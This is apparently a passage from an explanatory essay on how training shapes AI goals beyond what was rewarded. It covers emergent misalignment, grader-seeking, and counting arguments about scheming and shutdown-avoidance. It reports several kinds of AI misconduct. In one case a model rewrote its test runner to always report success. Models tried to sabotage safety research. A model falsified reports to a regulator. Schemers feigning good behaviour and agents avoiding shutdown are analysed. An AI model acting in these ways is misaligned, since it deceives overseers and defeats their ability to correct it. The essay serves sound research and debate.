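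The character seems to come from pretraining. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which has had no training as an assistant. It gave misaligned answers even more often than the assistant version did. The comparison is rough because the base model replied to everything with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a small web program, where it can be hard to tell a malicious answer from a security flaw.

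Studies of models' internal activations support this account. Betley and colleagues cite earlier OpenAI research that used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into separate features. Training on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that pushing a model's activations in this feature's direction made it misbehave on many kinds of task, so the feature is a cause of the behaviour. Training on bad advice also weakened features related to explaining things and giving advice, and restoring these made the model behave well again.

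### Rewarding good traits in one domain

If narrow training can bring out a bad character, it might also strengthen a good one. In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with reinforcement learning. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with realistic conversations in which they rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a second model for just as long on the usual data alone.

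The model with the new rewards did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users that differed from its training, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. It did worse by a statistically significant margin on three. In a narrower experiment, a model whose added conversations all concerned health improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One of these tests gave models programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, and the model's score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%.

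The gain came from the rewards rather than the conversations. When the researchers used the same conversations from all domains but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten tests they checked improved significantly. Refusals explain only part of the gain. The model with the new rewards refused more often on alignment tests (24% of the time, versus 13% for the other model), but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered.

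The health conversations never involved cheating on programming problems, but they did involve honesty, and the reward depended on it. The result is best described as an extrapolated preference. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their tests may share underlying traits with the training, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. But a single good character can't explain everything. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.1, and the strongest common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15–21% expected by chance.

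It is also unclear how much new behaviour the training produced. On fresh conversations that tested the rewarded traits, the ordinary model scored 0.41 and the specially trained one 0.61. The ordinary model already showed the traits quite often, so the training probably worked partly by making existing behaviour more common, as reinforcement learning often does.

The rewarded traits may also be harder to remove. After further fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while the score of a model without any of this reinforcement learning fell by 0.36. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, so the comparison doesn't show that the special rewards caused the difference.

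### When misbehaviour stays close to the training

Emergent misalignment is often limited. An open Qwen coding model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers in only a few per cent of cases. Betley and colleagues also cite a finding that at least 75% of the code in the training data had to be insecure for the effect to appear. Further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different field.

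The misbehaviour is also stronger in contexts that resemble the training. The model trained on number sequences gave the most misaligned answers when the questions were formatted like its training data. Models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in the form of Python code, including some models that had seemed unaffected when asked ordinary questions. Fine-tuning can also tie the misbehaviour to a trigger word. A model that passes a test in ordinary language may therefore still misbehave in a context closer to its training.

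Reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat often while causing almost no broader misalignment. In 2026, Redwood Research trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks with flawed tests. Both learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In some cases, gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on new programming tasks. But their scores on tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar misbehaviour stayed close to zero. When told during training that reward hacking was evil, the models briefly cheated less, then resumed, and still showed no broader misalignment.

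The training method is a more likely explanation for this than the choice of models, because both models became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad behaviour. Supervised examples come from another writer, so adopting a different character may be the easiest way for the model to predict them. Reinforcement learning starts from what the model already does, and the assistant can learn to cheat while otherwise staying much the same.

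But reinforcement learning doesn't always limit the damage to the trained behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which models first read about reward hacks and then practised on tasks that allowed them. At about the time the models learned to cheat, they also began trying to sabotage safety research. Reading about the hacks may have led them to associate cheating with a bad character, though the same project also found wider misalignment when models learned about the hacks from a prompt instead.

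How training on cheating generalizes probably also depends on what the cheating implies about the cheater. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite evidence that a model told to misbehave during training is less likely to misbehave later without that instruction, which resembles the result when users asked for insecure code. Recent pretraining text may also contain many examples of coding assistants that cheat without being malicious. If a corner-cutting programmer is 50 times as likely as a malicious assistant before training, and both cheat equally often, the corner-cutter will still be 50 times as likely after any number of cheated tests.

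The variety of the tasks may also have mattered. Redwood's models needed many different tricks, so they may have learned a set of techniques rather than a general disposition. Nearly all their training involved programming, and longer training might have had wider effects. Failed attempts to produce emergent misalignment may also go unpublished, which would make it seem more common than it is. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time, so the explanation remains uncertain.

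### Siding with the grader

A model can show no sign of a malicious character and still have a learned preference that affects many unrelated choices. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the study mentioned earlier, in which later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader. The model's reinforcement learning run included no safety training.

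The first tests concerned matters of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented articles and textbooks which implied that graders reward comprehensions and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer loops. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them) − (rate when the grader dislikes them).

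If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model influenced by neither authority would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the user would have a negative gap. Both copies' articles discuss comprehensions, so familiarity alone can't explain the gap.

The grader gap grew during training, but the gap between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed close to zero. So the training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

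The same preference affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task at any cost, while the early version behaved much the same in both cases.

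Preferences spread among the maze agents through overlapping features, but comprehensions needn't resemble anything that earned a reward. The model only needs a belief about what the grader thinks of them. The articles created the preference for comprehensions through a preference for pleasing graders, which reinforcement learning had strengthened. Højmark and colleagues don't settle whether the model wants approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal.

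They also measured Redwood's two reward-hacking models. Training to cheat had raised the grader gap of gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86 percentage points, while Kimi's changed far less. The original gpt-oss-120b already sided with graders to some extent, and the training made this preference much stronger. The trained model had shown almost no misalignment on tests of sabotage and malice, but those tests would have missed the stronger preference unless they also varied what the model believed about its grader.

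Olmo 3 showed no such effect, but models that do show it can change their behaviour towards an unrewarded variable without further reward. A delivery agent that shows the effect might ignore oaks for years, then start felling them after reading that its grader prefers open parks.

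## How much follows from counting the goals that fit the training data

A more general argument for expecting unrewarded preferences doesn't depend on any of the mechanisms described so far. Training determines the delivery agent's preferences about parcels, but not about trees, music or anything else that never affected its reward. Suppose there are ten such things, and the agent can like, dislike or ignore each of them. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible goals, all of which fit the training equally well. The agent ignores all ten things under only one of these goals, so a trained agent almost certainly cares about something that nobody rewarded.

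A counting argument is an inference that a kind of goal is likely because many of the goals that fit the training data are of that kind. A goal fits the training data if pursuing it would have produced the behaviour that training rewarded.

### Counting schemers

Carlsmith applies the argument to schemers, AI systems that behave well in training to gain power later. Suppose training rewards collecting gold coins. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as gold coins, something that nearly always came with gold coins, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or human happiness, as long as it wants them over the long term, because collecting coins now may keep its goal intact until it has more power. There seem to be many more ways to be a high-scoring schemer than a high-scoring model of any other kind.

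The strict version of the counting argument concludes that training will probably produce a schemer unless we have further reason to expect otherwise. Carlsmith doesn't rely on it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce each individual goal. Training may instead favour a whole class of goals, just as Bob may much prefer Mexican food in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The number of restaurants of each kind is then a poor guide to where he eats.

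Even an enormous ratio of schemer goals to other goals might not matter much. Suppose the ratio were 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, a figure Carlsmith made up for illustration, and each step of gradient descent could rule out half of the remaining candidates. A hundred steps would then be enough to offset the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong account of why training would avoid them, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of goals still matters. A model might also score well in training so that the staff who built it get raises, but few people would worry about this because it requires one very particular goal. Carlsmith calls the hazy version unprincipled and informal, and he suspects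 that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously.

A preference about trees fits the training because the trees never changed, whereas a schemer's goal would fit almost any training because the schemer works out what will score well and does it. Scheming requires a network to understand that it is in training and plan around this, which the agents that played CoinRun couldn't do.

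### A theorem about shutdown

Krakovna and Kramár formalized the counting argument in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward for each possible situation, or state. Their training-compatible goal set contains every goal for which the agent's actions were the best available in all the states it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level.

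Now put the delivery robot in a strange city from which it can't return to any place it knows. It can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state that counts only once, while the robot can visit the city's fountain again and again. Later visits count for less, by a discount factor γ for each step. The total weight of the visits is

V = Σₜ γ^(t−1) × P(at the fountain at step t),

summed over all steps from the first. If the robot gets to the fountain in one move and stays there, V is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

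Suppose the robot's goal assigns 20 to being shut down and 1 to being at the fountain. Shutting down is worth 20 and the fountain is worth 1 × 10 = 10, so the robot shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 1 and the fountain is worth 20 × 10 = 200, so the robot carries on. Training never involved either state, so the swapped goal fits the training data just as well as the original.

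The swap works for any place where V is above 1. If the city has n such places, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. No two goals share a counterpart, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set (90% if n is 9) lead the robot to avoid shutdown.

The discount factor determines which places qualify. If γ is 0.5, a place where the robot can stay has a V above 1 only if it is one move away. If γ is 0.9, any such place within 22 moves qualifies. As γ approaches 1, every place the robot can keep returning to eventually qualifies, and the share of goals for which the robot avoids shutdown rises.

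Krakovna and Kramár turn a share of goals into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the set. They also assume that no reward is negative. This matters because each visit to a place with a negative reward lowers the total. If the fountain were worth −1 and shutdown −5, staying at the fountain would total −10, and the robot would shut down.

The proof also fails for an agent that is completely indifferent by default. If the robot assigns zero to shutdown and to every place in the city, swapping one zero for another changes nothing. The theorem therefore can't show that a trained agent will have preferences about unfamiliar things, only what such preferences would tend to lead to. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly describes the result as analytic rather than experimental, and calls it an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent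 shutdown as a cost.

### Adding more ways to be switched off

The theorem counts shutdown as one state and the city as many. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much depends on this way of counting. He criticises an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which Krakovna and Kramár's work builds, and expects many of his criticisms to apply to its successors.

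Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. It might count sheep in one state and count them differently in another. Suppose the city has 9 places where the robot can stay, Dreamland has 90, and all 99 are one move away. If each is equally likely to be the robot's favourite, the robot enters Dreamland 90/99 of the time, or about 91%. The same kind of counting now implies that most agents will give up all influence over the world.

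If we accept this conclusion, developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we instead reply that a sensible agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same, we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states. The reply seems right, but it also applies to the city, where the robot may see most of the streets as much the same. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) also models shutdown as a set of states that an agent can't leave, but examines how easily an agent that accepts shutdown could stop doing so.

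Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values is a poor way to learn which values it is likely to have. If he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the numbers describes a possible person who would rob her, but his upbringing made him less likely to become that person than the one he is. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

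### The maze-solving network

Turner, whose theorems started this line of work, objects that training doesn't pick goals in this way. In common reinforcement learning methods, reward determines how strongly each update changes the network. That doesn't mean the network will contain its own reward function and try to maximise it.

Turner's evidence comes from a network in the cheese experiment described earlier. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right, and its distance from each affected the choice.

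A goal picked at random from the training-compatible set would hardly ever produce this. Those goals can favour anything in mazes unlike the training ones, such as reaching the bottom-left square, and most favour neither the cheese nor the top right. Turner had predicted the behaviour from a different idea, that networks develop motivations related to whatever regularly came with reward. Heading for the top right also isn't strictly a training-compatible goal, since an agent that reached that region still had to find the cheese.

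Krakovna replied that learning a goal from the set is a strong assumption that may not hold. But the theorem only has to predict that agents avoid shutdown, not where they will go in a maze. It could also cover a network with several goals that apply in different situations, as long as swapping the rewards of unvisited states gives another goal in the set. Another researcher, Daniel Filan, pointed out that an agent can act as if it were maximising a reward function without having one inside it. Turner answered that one can nearly always find such a function after seeing the behaviour, which doesn't help to predict the behaviour beforehand.

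Turner and Krakovna ended up closer than they began. Turner agreed that avoiding shutdown follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are likely to be true, and he still thought it fairly likely that AI systems would seek power for other reasons. Krakovna's reply keeps the swapped goal in the set, but doesn't show that it is as likely as the original, which the theorem's probability requires. In the maze, the cheese and the top right were far more likely targets than other squares.

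### The same argument about sums

Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute the inference itself in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will overfit, doing well on their training examples and badly on new ones.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked sums. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of rules that get all 992 training sums right is

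19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

which has about 430 million digits. Only one of those rules gets every other sum right too, and the share that gets even half of them right is too small for standard software to calculate. If all the rules were equally likely, the network would have had practically no chance of learning to add. It learned anyway.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment to rule out the explanation that networks can't represent the bad rules. Researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks classified nearly all their training examples correctly but did little better than guessing on new ones. An ordinary network got 98.5% of the new ones right, although many of the bad solutions had weights quite close to its own. Training could have ended at any of the bad solutions, but ordinary gradient descent avoided them.

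This seems to refute the strict version of the argument as a general rule, but it's weaker evidence about trees. The new sums used the same digits as the training sums, so the network had seen every kind of variation it would meet, but the delivery agent never saw the trees change. When inputs change in a new way, the outcome can depend on chance, as it did for the image classifiers that differed only in their random seed.

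Carlsmith accepts that his reasoning would have given overfitting a substantial probability, but thinks this would have been reasonable before anyone had trained these networks. We know that they don't usually overfit because people have trained them. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that he went golfing. We would have lost a bet that he went to a cinema, but this doesn't tell us much about whether he then ate at one of the city's thousand Chinese restaurants or one of its hundred Mexican ones.

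The success of neural networks is evidence against scheming only if someone can identify what training favours and show that schemers lack it. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone has done this. Training might favour networks that behave in the same way on new inputs, but a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. It might favour simplicity, but some people argue that schemers can have simpler goals. Belrose and Pope suggest two other candidates. Scheming seems to need long chains of reasoning, which are hard to fit into the shallow networks that a deep network partly resembles. A schemer must also change its behaviour sharply when small clues suggest it could escape, whereas networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change gradually. Carlsmith thinks this kind of evidence could easily outweigh a counting argument, and would rather see people develop it than debate counting arguments.

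### Equal chances of what?

Counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for the faces of a die, but Belrose and Pope point out that people design dice to land on each face equally often. It doesn't work for the angle at which a die comes to rest, because a falling die can be at any angle but almost never stops on a corner.

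The principle also gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. With three attitudes to each of ten things, the agent had a 1 in 59,049 chance of ignoring them all. If we count only whether it cares about each thing, the chance is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If we count only whether it cares about any of the ten, the chance is 1 in 2.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and we draw a random straight line from one side of the circle to the other. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we draw it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random on the edge, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random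 inside the circle.

Carlsmith thinks critics of the principle of indifference need to offer an alternative. If one of a town's 1,000 residents committed a murder and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to give each resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer. Critics who accept this but reject counting goals need to explain how the two cases differ.

The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle only to whatever explains the other facts. On this view, we could count possible goals if a network had a separate place for its goal, a "goal slot", and the goal there explained its behaviour. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view and also argue that networks are unlikely to have a goal slot. Machinery that could serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for the current one, and it can't take shortcuts that suit the task. Training a whole network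 for one task usually works better than joining separate parts.

They add that even an explicit inner goal may not describe what a system does. Imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes surgical plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With more and more plans to choose from, the planner might tell staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital's managers, because nothing like that made past plans look safe to the classifier. Carlsmith replies that some goals do explain behaviour. Someone who books a flight because they want to go to New York has an explicit goal, and an AI that plans this way would have one too. The dispute therefore partly depends on what kind of AI people build.

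### Counting settings instead of goals

Several defenders of counting say that they count the settings of a network's weights, or the computer programs, that would produce each rule or goal, and that they never meant to count the rules or goals themselves as equals. Steven Byrnes, in a later comment on the essay, calls counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin, because a short description leaves more bits free to take any value. Suppose a network has 20 bits. A rule that fixes 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce it. A rule that fixes 10 leaves 10 free, so only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings produce it, which makes it 1/32 as likely if all settings are equally likely.

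Counting the settings of a network's weights that produce each rule doesn't predict that networks overfit, since rules that generalise can have far more settings than rules that don't. It also fits the experiments in which random weights mostly produced simple rules. Turner agrees that settings are a better thing to count, but doubts that anyone understands large networks well enough to say how many settings lead to scheming. And once each goal counts in proportion to its number of settings, the number of goals no longer adds much to the argument.

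Even a correct count of a network's possible weight settings leaves out how training selects among them. One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued that of all the weight settings that would make an enormous network superintelligent, only a tiny fraction would make it friendly. The post's author compared this to DNA. Of all the sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any may produce one with legs, but evolution keeps producing legs because they help. The author still accepts counting as some evidence, but thinks it is weaker when what is counted has less to do with how developers train the system.

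### Ten weights and several answers

We can't count goals that vary by degree, because there are infinitely many of them. Instead we need a measure, which assigns a probability to each range of possible goals. Suppose the delivery agent values a parcel at 1 and has ten weights, one for each of ten unrewarded variables. We can call it roughly indifferent if all ten weights are within 0.1 of zero. If the weights are independent and each has probability p of being that small, the probability of rough indifference is p¹⁰.

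| Distribution of each weight | One weight within 0.1 of zero | All ten within 0.1 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Bell curve around 0, standard deviation 0.3 | 26% | about 1 in 680,000 |
| Bell curve around 0, standard deviation 0.05 | 95% | 63% |
| Bell curve around 0, standard deviation 0.01 | almost 100% | almost certain |
| Bell curve around 0.6, standard deviation 0.01 | almost 0% | almost impossible |

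Every row describes agents that fit the training equally well. A weight is unlikely to be exactly zero in any row, so nearly all training-compatible goals include some preference about unrewarded variables. But when the weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, most of these preferences are too weak to notice in ordinary situations.

Whether a preference is weak depends on how much the agent can change. If the agent can plant 1,000 trees, its weight on trees has to be within 0.0001 of zero to keep their total value below a tenth of a parcel. If the weight has a standard deviation of 0.01, the probability of this is only 0.8%. A narrow measure therefore supports indifference only while the agent's effects on the world stay small.

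### Which measure fits which variable

Which row applies depends on the distribution of weights that training actually produces. When a variable never changed in training and the network represents it separately from everything rewarded, the usual small starting weights support the narrow bell curve and indifference by default, unless later layers magnify their effect.

If the network instead represents trees partly with the features it uses for parcels, the centre of the distribution moves (last row of the table). A tree was worth 0.6 to the two-number agent, and training many copies with the same features would give 0.6 each time, apart from small leftovers. Counting goals would lead us to expect, correctly, that the agents care about trees, but also that as many hate trees as love them. The overlap in features lets us predict whether the agents will love or hate trees.

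For wall colours, the right measure is narrow when preferences are strong enough to cause detours, because detours meant fewer parcels in training. It can be much wider when preferences only break ties.

Counting works best for things that always came with the reward. Suppose each delivery also switched on a light, rang a bell and opened a gate, and the network found all four signals equally easy to learn. If the random seed decided which one the agent came to pursue, the agent would have a 75% chance of pursuing something other than parcels. Equal chances make sense here because we assumed that training treats the signals alike. If the light were much easier to learn than the rest, nearly every copy of the agent would pursue lights, however many other signals there were.

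A pretrained language model begins with attitudes from its pretraining text, so neither a uniform measure nor a bell curve around zero is a good starting point. Far more people write in favour of old trees than against them, so the model is more likely to favour oaks than to hate them, even though both attitudes fit the delivery training.

The shutdown theorem depends less on how wide the measure is, because dividing all the robot's values by 100 doesn't change which option is best. In a city with no parcels, even tiny preferences could therefore decide whether the robot shuts down. The theorem requires symmetry, meaning that shutdown is as likely as any new place to get a high value. Shared representations would probably break this symmetry, since new streets look like the streets where the robot used to deliver parcels, while a robot that is switched off sees nothing. If this resemblance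 gives the new streets a positive value, the robot has a reason to stay on that doesn't depend on how many streets there are.

Nobody has shown how often training gives each possible long-term goal to a network that understands it is in training. We therefore can't work out how likely scheming is by counting the goals that could lead to it, though the number of such goals is a reason to test for scheming.
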